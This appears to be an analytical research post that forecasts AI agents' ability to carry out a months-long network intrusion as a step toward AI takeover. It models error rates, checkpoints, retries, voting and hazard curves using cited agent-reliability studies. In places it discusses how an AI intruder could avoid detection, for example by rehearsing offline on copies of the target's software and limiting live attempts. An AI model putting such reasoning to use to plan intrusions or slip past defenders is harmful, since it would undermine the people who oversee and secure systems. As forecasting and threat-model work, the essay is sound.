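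A live intrusion falls somewhere between the two. The intruder can test whether a password works, but the defenders may notice the attempt. A programmer can rerun a failing test ten thousand times with little effort, while an intruder who tries ten thousand passwords will usually lock the account and set off an alarm. Forecasters should therefore extrapolate from success on easily checked software mainly to work that the intruder can do offline, such as studying a copy of the target's software.

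Some long tasks may also be hard for reasons that have little to do with length, and splitting them into shorter tasks doesn't help with those. Lawrence Chan's *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* lists several, including that long tasks require narrower expertise and that taste (skill at choosing good designs and experiments) matters more in them. If a tool takes 80 hours to build because it requires rare knowledge of industrial controllers, an agent without that knowledge will fail on the first eight-hour piece as well as on the whole job.

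### The piece that will not split

The longest-stretch count is a compromise between the other two. Suppose 420 of the campaign's 480 hours can be split into short tasks, but the other 60 can't, because the intruder has to learn how one unfamiliar system behaves while building a tool for it. Under the rough rule, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 40% chance of completing those 60 hours of work. This is five times its chance under the one-task count, but less than half its chance of completing a single eight-hour day.

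The agent's chance of completing the whole campaign is 40% only if the other 420 hours are certain to succeed. The method also gives 40% for a campaign with two separate 60-hour stretches, although the chance of completing both would be 16% if they were independent. The method's answer is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the agent's chance of success in one attempt. Raising that limit would also take time, since an 80% chance on the 60-hour part requires a horizon of 240 hours, or 2.6 more doublings.

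The larger difficulty is identifying the inseparable part beforehand. Someone experienced in similar intrusions could name the kinds of work that are usually hard to hand over. The target's own engineers could do better, since they know which of their systems is old, odd and undocumented, but they are unlikely to help. Someone writing a takeover scenario without a particular target has neither kind of knowledge. That part may not even exist when the campaign begins, if the defenders install an unfamiliar product in week six. Records of past intrusions can show that somebody spent 60 hours on a tool, but not whether two people could have shared the job. Researchers could test this directly on a simulated network by replacing the worker halfway through and measuring how much progress is lost.

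Cotra passes on an idea from her colleague Tom Cunningham that seems to avoid the problem. He suggests measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need. Searching through a long novel then counts as about a minute's work instead of ten hours'. Cotra's candidate for a true year-long task is a mathematician struggling with one hard conjecture for a year before the breakthrough, because extra people would presumably not have helped much.

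Team time works well for jobs that people can do in parallel, but less well for an intrusion, where the days' work often has to be done in order. If each day's work needs only a one-page brief but can't start until the previous day's work is done, a large team is no faster than one person, and team time is still 480 hours. Yet a different person could easily take over each day. A forecaster who used team time would therefore overestimate the difficulty of any operation that people can hand off but can't speed up.

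Cotra predicted from Cunningham's idea that if long tasks are easier than their length in hours implies, horizons measured in one person's hours should start to grow faster and faster from about March 2026. There is little sign of this so far. The doubling time of 3.6 months given for recent models in November is almost the same as the 3.5 months Cotra calculates for 2025, and a horizon of about a work week is well below the 100 hours or more she guessed for the end of 2026. This is weak evidence against easy splitting, though, because METR picks tasks that are hard to split, where the speed-up would show least.

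### Are hours the right unit?

All of these methods divide one number of hours by another. In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Scholl (2025) doubts that the result means much. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. Scholl asks whether Amundsen's achievement was, in any coherent sense, three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel, finding the laws of electromagnetism and persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine are all difficult, but their difficulties seem to have no common unit.

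Scholl's second complaint concerns the choice of tasks. Benchmarks need problems with precise, checkable answers. These tend to be easier than problems where nobody yet knows what a solution would look like, and Scholl shares Kwa's worry that developers train on benchmark problems. Success on benchmarks may therefore be poor evidence of when AI systems could conquer humanity. Scholl compares this kind of prediction to forecasting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. He grants that weak results are informative about current systems, since a model that can't operate a mouse cursor probably can't redesign itself.

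Several commenters replied that the trend is an empirical pattern and doesn't need a theory behind it. One compared it to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as developers add data and computing power. Nobody can explain from first principles why lower prediction error comes with so many useful abilities, but it does. Scholl had also argued that horizons fail to describe differences between people, such as what set Isaac Newton apart. Another commenter replied that AI systems have different bottlenecks from people, so a measure that is useless for people could still be useful for AI systems.

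METR's further defence is that its horizons grow so quickly that even a tenfold error in them would shift the arrival of any given ability by only about two years. That assumes a doubling time of seven months; at 3.6 months, the shift would be about one year. So a forecaster doesn't need to know the exact ratio between benchmark hours and intrusion hours, provided that it is roughly constant.

People disagree about whether the horizon trend can help predict an AI takeover. Ho cites an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu which suggests that the same method, applied to chess, would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The analysis relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but computer chess did improve steadily for decades, and nobody could have used that trend to date the first AI-run intrusion. A commenter who supported Scholl made a similar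 distinction, saying they had become slightly more confident from METR's results that horizons grow at similar rates in different fields, but had learned almost nothing about how close AI systems are to taking over the world. Scholl adds that scaling laws are better supported than the horizon trend, and that even they don't clearly constrain forecasts of when particular abilities will arrive.

The commenters make a good case for extrapolating the horizon itself, but a weaker one for using it to predict a takeover date, especially for some scenario steps. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so the hours estimated for a technical intrusion are at least similar to the hours it measures. The suite has nothing comparable to winning the loyalty of army officers, so a forecaster who assigns that step 2,000 hours is mostly guessing. For intrusions, forecasters can also skip estimating hours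 and measure how far agents get on simulated networks.

### What the choice depends on

For steps that can reasonably be measured in hours, whether to count the campaign as one task or many depends largely on facts about agents and their targets. Suppose an agent misreads a map of the network on day five. If a check that evening catches the mistake, the campaign loses a day, and a forecaster who treats it as a chain of day-long tasks will be close to the truth. If the check misses the mistake, it carries over into later tasks, and the campaign starts to behave like one long task.

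Anyone who gives every day-long link the same chance of success assumes that the agent is about as likely to fail on day 50 as on day one. Failures could become more common as old notes pile up and the network stops matching the plan, or rarer as the agent learns how its environment works.

Dividing a campaign among workers also requires passing on what the next worker has to know. A password and a list of servers fit on one page. The reasons behind forty earlier decisions take longer to write down, and a feel for how the defenders react may never be written down at all. The more a campaign depends on knowledge that is hard to pass on, the longer its inseparable stretches will be.

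It also matters whether the agent can retry a failed step, which depends on the target as much as on the agent. An agent can rebuild a broken tool as often as its budget allows. But if a fake email alarms the person who receives it, the agent can't undo that person's suspicion by restoring a saved copy of the previous day's work.

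## How do errors add up along a chain, and what do checkpoints change?

The simplest assumption about errors is that an agent is equally likely to ruin the campaign in any hour of it. The chance of a fatal error in the next unit of work, given that none has occurred so far, is the hazard rate. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord shows that a constant hazard rate fits METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve does. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

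S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of getting through 40 hours of work and a 25% chance of getting through 80. The 480-hour campaign is twelve times as long as the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is 2^(−12), or about 0.02%.

The rough rule p = h / (h + t) gave 8% for the same campaign. The two formulas nearly agree for an eight-hour day (87% with a constant hazard rate, 83% with the rough rule), but they diverge for tasks much longer than the horizon, because the rough rule implies that the hazard rate falls as the work goes on. A constant rate is a better starting point for studying chains, because splitting a task then doesn't by itself change the chance of success.

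### Splitting changes nothing by itself

Suppose the forecaster cuts the campaign into sixty eight-hour links. The agent's chance of completing each one is 2^(−8/40), or 87.1%. Multiplying the sixty chances together again gives about 0.02% for the whole campaign. Twelve 40-hour links at 50% each give the same result, one in 4,096. As Ord puts it, an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has only a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

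So the 87% doesn't show that the agent could complete the campaign. A chain of short tasks is easier than one long task only if something between the links stops one failure from ending the campaign.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 70 chains of 16 maths problems, where each problem needed the previous answer. The model solved every problem in 64 chains when it did a whole chain in one go, and in 65 when it did one problem at a time with the full history. It got all 70 chains right when it saw only the earlier answers it needed and a second call to the model accepted or rejected each result. The differences are small, and the last version changed the prompts as well as adding a check, so the check may not account for all of the improvement.

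### Three attempts per link

Now suppose there is a checkpoint after each link and the agent gets up to three attempts at it. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and v the chance that it fails in a way that the checkpoint detects and the campaign survives. The agent succeeds on the first attempt with probability s, on the second with probability v × s, and on the third with probability v² × s. The chance of completing the link is therefore

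s(1 + v + v²)

and the chance of completing the chain is that number to the power of sixty. In the table, s is always 87.1%, and the last column shows what would happen if the agent could retry each link without limit.

| Assumptions | v | One link | Sixty links | Sixty links, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per link | – | 87.1% | 0.02% | – |
| Three attempts, perfect checks | 12.9% | 99.8% | 88% | 100% |
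| As above, but one failure in ten is silent | 11.7% | 98.4% | 38% | 41% |
| As above, and each detected failure has a 5% chance of exposing the operation for good | 11.1% | 97.8% | 26% | 28% |

Perfect checks raise the agent's chance of success from almost none to a good one, and the retries add only about 15% to the work. The measured horizon may already include part of this gain, since agents test some of their own work during METR's tasks.

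With checkpoints, the chance of success depends heavily on the length of the links. If checks are perfect and the intruder gets three attempts at each link, a chain of twelve 40-hour links has a 20% chance of success, compared with 88% for sixty eight-hour links. Shorter links do better because each attempt is more likely to succeed and each failure wastes less work. But checks take time, so very short links are inefficient. Zhao and colleagues derive the spacing that minimises total work when checks are perfect and retries unlimited. For this campaign, their formula gives links of about seven hours if a check takes one hour, and about 13 hours if it takes four. With eight-hour links and one-hour checks, the campaign would take about 620 hours on average, including failed attempts. An intruder who checked only at the end and restarted from the beginning after each failure would need nearly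 two million hours.

They also tested rollback, returning to the last good checkpoint after a failed check. On 16-step chains of arithmetic with large numbers, GPT-6 Astra completed 51 of 100 without checks. On another 100 chains, with a check every four steps and a rollback after each failed check, it completed 99. The check was a program that worked out the right answer separately, and few steps of an intrusion have a comparable check.

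### What the checks miss

In the table, silent errors do more damage than any other flaw. The first attempt at a link has only a 1.3% chance of producing one, but the chain has sixty links. Even unlimited attempts would raise the chance of success only from 38% to 41%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that retrying makes the agent less likely to run out of attempts but doesn't change the share of accepted results that are wrong. In the campaign, that share is about one in 68. Their formula requires it to be below one in 570 for a 90% chance of an error-free chain, so the checks would have to catch nearly 99% of failures instead of 90%.

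Silent errors also limit how much shorter links can help. If a tenth of all failures are silent, the agent still faces a tenth of the original hazard rate, even with very short links and unlimited attempts. The campaign is then as risky as 48 hours of unchecked work, which the agent completes 44% of the time. Checks that catch 90% of failures can therefore, at best, make a 40-hour horizon equivalent to a 400-hour one.

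The one-in-ten share of silent failures is an assumption, and in practice the share can be much higher. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on producing three-dimensional parts to a specification with computer-aided design. Agents that worked in a single pass declared success on 153 of 156 attempts, but in 22 cases the part looked valid and failed at least one requirement. These silent failures made up about four in ten of all their failures. Agents that had to measure the part before claiming success had only five silent failures, about one in seven of their failures. With three attempts per link, the campaign's chance of success would be about 3% if its failures were silent as often as the single-pass group's, and 26% if they were silent as often as the measuring group's. The shares of silent failures come from a small set of design tasks, so they show how much a simple measurement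 can help but are not estimates of how often an intruder's errors would be silent.

The formula also treats every link as equally hard, but a check is least trustworthy on the hardest links. Suppose an agent succeeds on only 5% of attempts at some link, and the check misses one failure in ten. Wrong results then pass the check almost twice as often as right ones, so about two-thirds of accepted results are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics, where answers that passed a check only after many attempts were more often wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), a study of programming, found that when wrong answers have a cost, further attempts can soon do more harm than good. An intruder therefore has reason to distrust a link that passes its check only on the tenth try.

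### Errors that show only weeks later

Some links, such as trying a stolen password, have a clear test of success, but others have none when the work is done. An intruder may choose a hiding place that the defenders search every quarter, or build the whole plan on a wrong guess about which server holds the backups, and see no sign of the mistake at the time.

Suppose 55 of the sixty links have perfect checks and the other five can't be tested until the end of the campaign. Those five take 40 hours in total, so the agent has a 50% chance of getting them all right, and its chance of completing the whole campaign falls from 88% to 44%. With twelve untestable links, it falls to 17%. Under a constant hazard rate, every 40 hours of untestable work halves the agent's chance of success, whether those hours are consecutive or spread over three months. This is a problem for the longest-stretch count,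 which would leave out twelve separate untestable days because each is only eight hours long.

An intruder that discovers a mistake late can sometimes recover by going back to the checkpoint before it and redoing everything since, but only if it knows where the mistake was. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from many intermediate points of failed runs to find where the chance of success had dropped. They also asked four of OpenAI's models to read the same runs and name the first mistake. Only seven of 188 answers named the step where the agent's chances fell most. The models often chose a step where the chances had not fallen at all, or one after they had already fallen.

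Returning to an earlier checkpoint may also bring the mistake back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs, mostly of teams of agents answering research questions. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before it showed was two-thirds of the run's length. In a sixty-day campaign, a mistake made on day 11 would come to light around day 51. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. The agents often changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

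These runs were selected from failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often a check rescues a run. Another limitation is that a language model classified them. Still, the runs suggest that a checkpoint should include a review of the plan as well as a saved copy of the work.

### Failures that cannot be undone

The last row of the table assumes that 5% of detected failures permanently expose the operation. The agent can expect about eight detected failures in a complete campaign, so even this small risk cuts its chance of success from 38% to 26%. If 20% of detected failures exposed the operation, its chance of success would be 8%. The true exposure rate depends on the defenders and on what the agent was doing when it failed.

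Retries are much safer offline than on the target's network, so an intruder could rehearse on a copy of the target's software, if one is available, and make as few live attempts as possible.

An action can take effect even when it seems to have failed. An agent might create a hidden account, lose the connection before it gets confirmation, and assume that the attempt failed. If it tries again, defenders have two unexplained accounts to find. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents became more reliable when they checked the state of the outside system before repeating an action. Restoring a checkpoint can cause the same problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that agents restored by current checkpointing software can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Its 95 runs give little evidence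 about such damage, since almost none of them interacted with a system that anyone else used.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a long chain using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

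The system called a language model separately for each move. The model received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and cheap by 2025 standards. It made roughly one error per thousand moves, so a chain without error correction would almost certainly have failed within the first few thousand moves.

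To correct errors, the system took a vote on each move. It kept asking the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same, then the right answer wins by a margin of k votes with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 0.1% chance of any error over the whole puzzle. The margin needed grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

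The system also threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that such answers were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, and that they made it more likely that two votes on the same move would both be wrong. The full run solved the puzzle without an error. Three votes settled most moves, though one move took 18 rounds.

Unlike the checkpoints in the table, this method doesn't require a test of whether a result is right, only that right answers agree with one another more often than wrong ones do. In principle, the same vote would give the intrusion campaign an 82% chance of success, with about four attempts per link. But two skilled intruders who each spent a day mapping a network would produce different maps, which a vote can't count as the same answer. If the work was on the live network, the repeated attempts would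 also give the defenders more chances to notice an intruder.

The puzzle suits the method in other ways. The model had the strategy from the start, because the experiment was designed to test whether it could follow instructions, not devise a plan. A short list describes the whole position, so a fresh call needs no other history. A wrong vote leaves the disks where they were. The researchers also knew the right move at every step, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose the margin before the full run. In a small follow-up, they had agents divide up the work themselves and reported promising results on multiplying large numbers, but multiplication also has a known procedure.

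The result is good evidence that a very long chain can succeed even when each step is slightly unreliable. It is much weaker evidence about an intrusion, where someone must first find steps that are this small and this easy to compare.

### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Both voting and retrying work best if the attempts fail independently. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle that is only slightly less orderly. The player swaps a row of red pieces with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces of each colour, the solution takes 195 moves. The model again had the winning strategy in its instructions.

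OpenAI's o4-mini, with voting, solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12, and none with 13. Most moves were easy for it, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way: when it wrote down the new position, it tended to lose one piece from a long row of identical ones. On those moves, more voting only reinforced the mistake. Having the model work out eight moves ahead from several starting points and compare the overlapping predictions raised its success rate with 13 pieces to 76%.

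Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models made mistakes on different moves, so asking a second model might help. But models can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the 91% of the best single model.

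Less orderly work shows the same pattern. Shen and colleagues had one agent attempt 150 real programming tasks eight times each. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28, so retrying could make a difference only on the remaining 45. This agrees with Fithian's finding that most of an agent's runs on a METR task end the same way.

Retrying can help much less than it would if attempts were independent. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) reports that a coding agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of a set of programming tasks on the first attempt. With independent attempts, it would have solved 98.6% within three, but it solved only 81.2%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts staying in the agent's context, the text it works from, and misleading it the next time. The evidence for this is thin, though it may well happen. Yang chose the one free number in the paper's model to reproduce the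 81.2%, and two other agents that started afresh each time also fell far short of what independence predicts. Yang attributes their shortfall to some tasks being harder than others, which could explain much of Verdent's as well.

Telling an agent that it has made a mistake may not be enough either, and false alarms can introduce new errors. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a weak model's answers, of which 473 were wrong. Retrying fixed only 58 of those and made 50 of the 67 right answers flagged by mistake wrong, for a net gain of eight right answers.

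Even a small share of impossible links can greatly reduce the campaign's chance of success. Suppose the agent's average success rate on a first attempt is still 87.1%, but it fails 1% of links every time. With perfect checks and three attempts per link, its chance of completing all sixty falls from 88% to 49%. Repeating the same approach would not get it past an impossible link, so it would need a different method, a different model, or a route through the network that avoids the link.

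## Does an agent's failure rate change as a task goes on?

Ord assumed a constant hazard rate in 2025 partly because it was simple: the curve has one free parameter, while METR's has two. But Ord's paper noted that the assumption seemed to fail for people. The human experts succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would have left them with 0.4%. (The paper gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate with each doubling of task length, and a constant hazard rate squares it.)

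In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption for AI agents too. The reason was a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale and k sets how the hazard rate changes. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord puts the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6 and the human value at 0.37. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but about the same k as older ones.

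METR's log-logistic curve still fits slightly better than the Weibull curve. The two give nearly the same predictions for tasks near the 50% horizon but different ones for very short and very long tasks. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the log-logistic curve, and it isn't possible to tell from the data which is right. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seemed more plausible beforehand.

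For the agent with a 40-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate, 24 minutes under the rough rule and two minutes with k = 0.6. This is a problem for the chain count because the more finely a forecaster divides the campaign, the more the result depends on success rates for short tasks, where the curves differ.

### One long run or sixty fresh starts

The table applies each curve to the 480-hour campaign, keeping the 50% horizon at 40 hours. In the last column, a fresh agent starts each eight-hour link and gets one attempt.

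| Assumption | One agent, 480 hours | One eight-hour link | Sixty fresh links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (k = 1) | 0.02% | 87% | 0.02% |
| Rough rule | 8% | 83% | 1 in 56,000 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.6% | 77% | 1 in 7.5 million |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 18% | 68% | 1 in 9 billion |

If the hazard rate falls during a task, an agent is most likely to fail in the first hours. Dividing a plan among sixty fresh agents means getting through those hours sixty times instead of once. One forecaster concludes from this that dividing a long plan among fresh agents is strictly worse than letting a single agent attempt the whole plan repeatedly. A months-long operation would then be easier as one task than as a chain of short ones.

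That comparison gives the lone agent many attempts but each fresh agent only one. With k = 0.6, a lone agent that makes ten attempts at the whole campaign has a 38% chance of succeeding at least once, and could need 4,800 hours of work. If the fresh agents get three attempts at each link and perfect checks, they have a 47% chance and need about 620 hours. They would have an 88% chance with a constant hazard rate, so a falling hazard rate does lower the chain's chance of success. But it makes the chain worse than the lone agent only if checkpoints are missing or poor.

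The argument also assumes that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works and that a handover loses this advantage. METR's data don't show either, because they record only whether each run succeeded at the end, and each task has only one length. Hamilton's curve therefore describes how success differs between short and long tasks, not how the hazard rate changes during a single run.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

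An average hazard rate can fall even if no agent becomes safer as it works. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks, with a 1% chance of failure each hour, and 100 hard tasks, with a 10% chance. In the first hour, it fails 11 of the 200, or 5.5%. After 40 hours, about 67 of the easy runs are still going but only one or two of the hard ones, so the failure rate in the next hour is about 1.2%. The rate has fallen because most of the hard runs have ended, while each remaining run is as risky as it was at the start.

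Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. The mathematics is short. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard rate r per hour, so that the agent completes it with probability e^(−rt). Suppose also that r varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, which has density h·e^(−hr). The average success rate on tasks of length t is then

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) · h·e^(−hr) dr = h / (h + t) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

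Under the rough rule, the apparent hazard rate is 1/(h + t), where h is the time horizon and t is the time elapsed. For a 40-hour horizon, it falls from 2.5% per hour at the start to 0.19% per hour after 480 hours, even though every task in the mixture has a constant hazard rate.

The result doesn't depend on the exponential distribution. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less can come from a mixture of constant hazard rates, as can any log-logistic curve that isn't too steep. Other mixtures give the same curves even though the hazard rate rises within every task. In one simulation, Zhao used tasks whose hazard rates were constant but differed from task to task. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that Ord took as evidence of a falling hazard rate.

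If the mixture explanation is right, the argument against using fresh agents no longer holds. Suppose all sixty links of a campaign share one hazard rate r, perhaps because the same defenders guard the whole network. The chance of completing them is e^(−480r) whether one agent does the work or sixty do, and the average over campaigns is 8% in both cases. The table's figure of one in 56,000 comes from drawing a new hazard rate for every link, which assumes that the links' rates are unrelated. Under that assumption, a lone agent would face the same sixty draws and do no better. Splitting the work therefore makes no difference at either extreme, and real campaigns probably fall somewhere in between.

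With this mixture, the 8% is an average over easy and hard campaigns. For a campaign of median difficulty, the chance of success is 0.02%, the same as with a constant hazard rate. For the easiest tenth of campaigns, it is at least 28%, and that tenth accounts for about three-quarters of all successes. The easy networks therefore matter most to a forecaster asking whether an agent could break into at least one of many. For a particular well-defended target, an estimate of 8% would be far too high.

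### Which data would tell the explanations apart

Repeated runs of the same task can help show how much tasks differ in difficulty, because the more they differ, the more often two runs of the same task have the same outcome. If an agent succeeds on half of its runs across a set of 40-hour tasks, and all the tasks are equally hard, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If each task instead has a constant hazard rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution across tasks, both runs succeed 33% of the time. If the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both runs succeed 50% of the time.

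The more often an agent's runs on the same task agree, the more of the apparent fall in the hazard rate comes from differences between tasks. With enough agreement, these differences would make the hazard rate seem to fall even faster than it does in METR's data, so the rate within each task would have to be rising. In the example, a rate of 41% would correspond to k = 2 within tasks. METR's runs do agree often. In Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis, all of an agent's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases.

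Zhao used repeated runs to re-analyse METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks, but signs that it rises for models with horizons above 100 minutes. In the older set of 170 tasks, all five such models had estimates that indicated a rising rate, with 95% intervals that excluded a constant one. In the January 2026 suite, the same was true of nine models out of ten, but of none when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times METR had measured. Runs launched together may also fail together because of a server fault, for example, which would make the hazard rate seem to rise. Zhao reports that a separate anonymous analysis of METR's data also found a rising hazard rate (k above 1) after correcting for differences between tasks.

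Even with repeated runs, researchers cannot tell from final results alone whether the hazard rate rises during a run or longer tasks are harder from the start. Inferring anything about the course of a run from its final result requires assuming that the first eight hours of a long task are as hard as a separate eight-hour task. They may be harder, for example because a longer task comes with more material to read. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and by running the same task at two lengths.

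Zhao did this with chains of arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step multiplied the previous result by an entry from one list and added an entry from the other. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length, with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

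In a further experiment, most of this difference came from the longer lists in the prompt. Asking Qwen3-8B for more steps had little effect. The drop was larger for a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task went on to step 96. Longer lists accounted for about half of that drop.

The hazard rate also rose within runs. In the first experiment, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than the first 24 steps would predict if the hazard rate were constant. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its failure rate fell back to that of a short task. A fresh start helped, contrary to what the argument against fresh agents predicts. However, these are small models doing arithmetic, and the fresh start came with an intermediate result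 known to be right, whereas an intruder's notes from day 24 might be wrong.

### Models that see their own mistakes

A model may also fail more often because its earlier mistakes are still in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

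The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. This decline was not just old errors carried forward, because the researchers counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

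To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn one, so some of the decline came from the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, so it tends to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

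With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on them. But they too got worse as the researchers added errors to the history. Removing old turns from the context helped. Telling models to recheck the total gave mixed results, because the checks used up context and sometimes introduced new errors.

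Reasoning made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models with reasoning were about as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards solving the task instead of continuing the text, and because these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. Most strong agents now reason before acting, so the basic form of self-conditioning may matter less for forecasts than the 2025 results suggest.

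Self-conditioning may still occur in harder work. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that earlier errors in the context can still lead models into mistakes on problems they would otherwise answer confidently. Its tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now well behind the strongest models. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They concede that these judgements are subjective, and an agent might repeat a useless search because it has no better idea.

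Differences in difficulty could also explain other evidence that an agent's failure rate changes during a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the agent, or the code may have been hard to edit.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones, and for most of the models the drop was steeper than it would be if errors were independent. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist in their errors. Average success then fell to 51% on long tasks but levelled off at 52% on very long ones. One model, DeepSeek V3, failed early in 2% of short tasks and 11% of very long ones. Errors that build up over a long run can't explain that increase. It seems more likely that the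 longest tasks were harder from the beginning, as in Zhao's arithmetic.

Self-conditioning gives a reason to split work among fresh agents, since each one starts with no record of earlier mistakes. But the effects of those mistakes remain. If an agent has locked an account on the target's network, its successor will find the account locked and not know why. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers deleted a failed step and let the agent retry from a clean context. The agent repeated the failed action more often than under the other conditions, and its success rate didn't improve.

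Some kinds of information are also easier to disturb than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter while processing simple items, and inserted blocks of extra text into the context. The extra text damaged the counter far more than the work on each item. An agent in an intrusion could likewise keep carrying out single commands correctly after losing track of which machines it had searched.

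### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

Lawrence Chan lists five possible explanations for failure on long tasks, including the need for taste and the need for narrow expertise, which came up earlier. The explanations differ in how much splitting a task into shorter ones would help.

| Why agents fail on long tasks | Effect of splitting the work | Count favoured |
|---|---|---|
| More steps give more chances for a random error | Large, if checkpoints catch the errors | Chain |
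| Long runs take the agent into unfamiliar situations, or fill its context with its own errors | Large, if each link starts with a short and accurate brief | Chain |
| Agents manage time and resources badly | Partial, because someone must still divide the budget | One-task, for the planning |
| Long tasks are less well defined and need more taste | Small, because bad choices show up late | One-task or longest-stretch |
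| Long tasks need narrower expertise | None, if the agent lacks the skill | None of the three |

Chan is sure that random errors are part of the explanation, but warns against treating the hours a task takes a human as a count of the agent's steps. A simple version of the random-error explanation also can't show why the same agent has very different horizons in different kinds of work. Chan's other objection is that the measured failure rate falls during a task, but the mixture explanation makes this objection much weaker.

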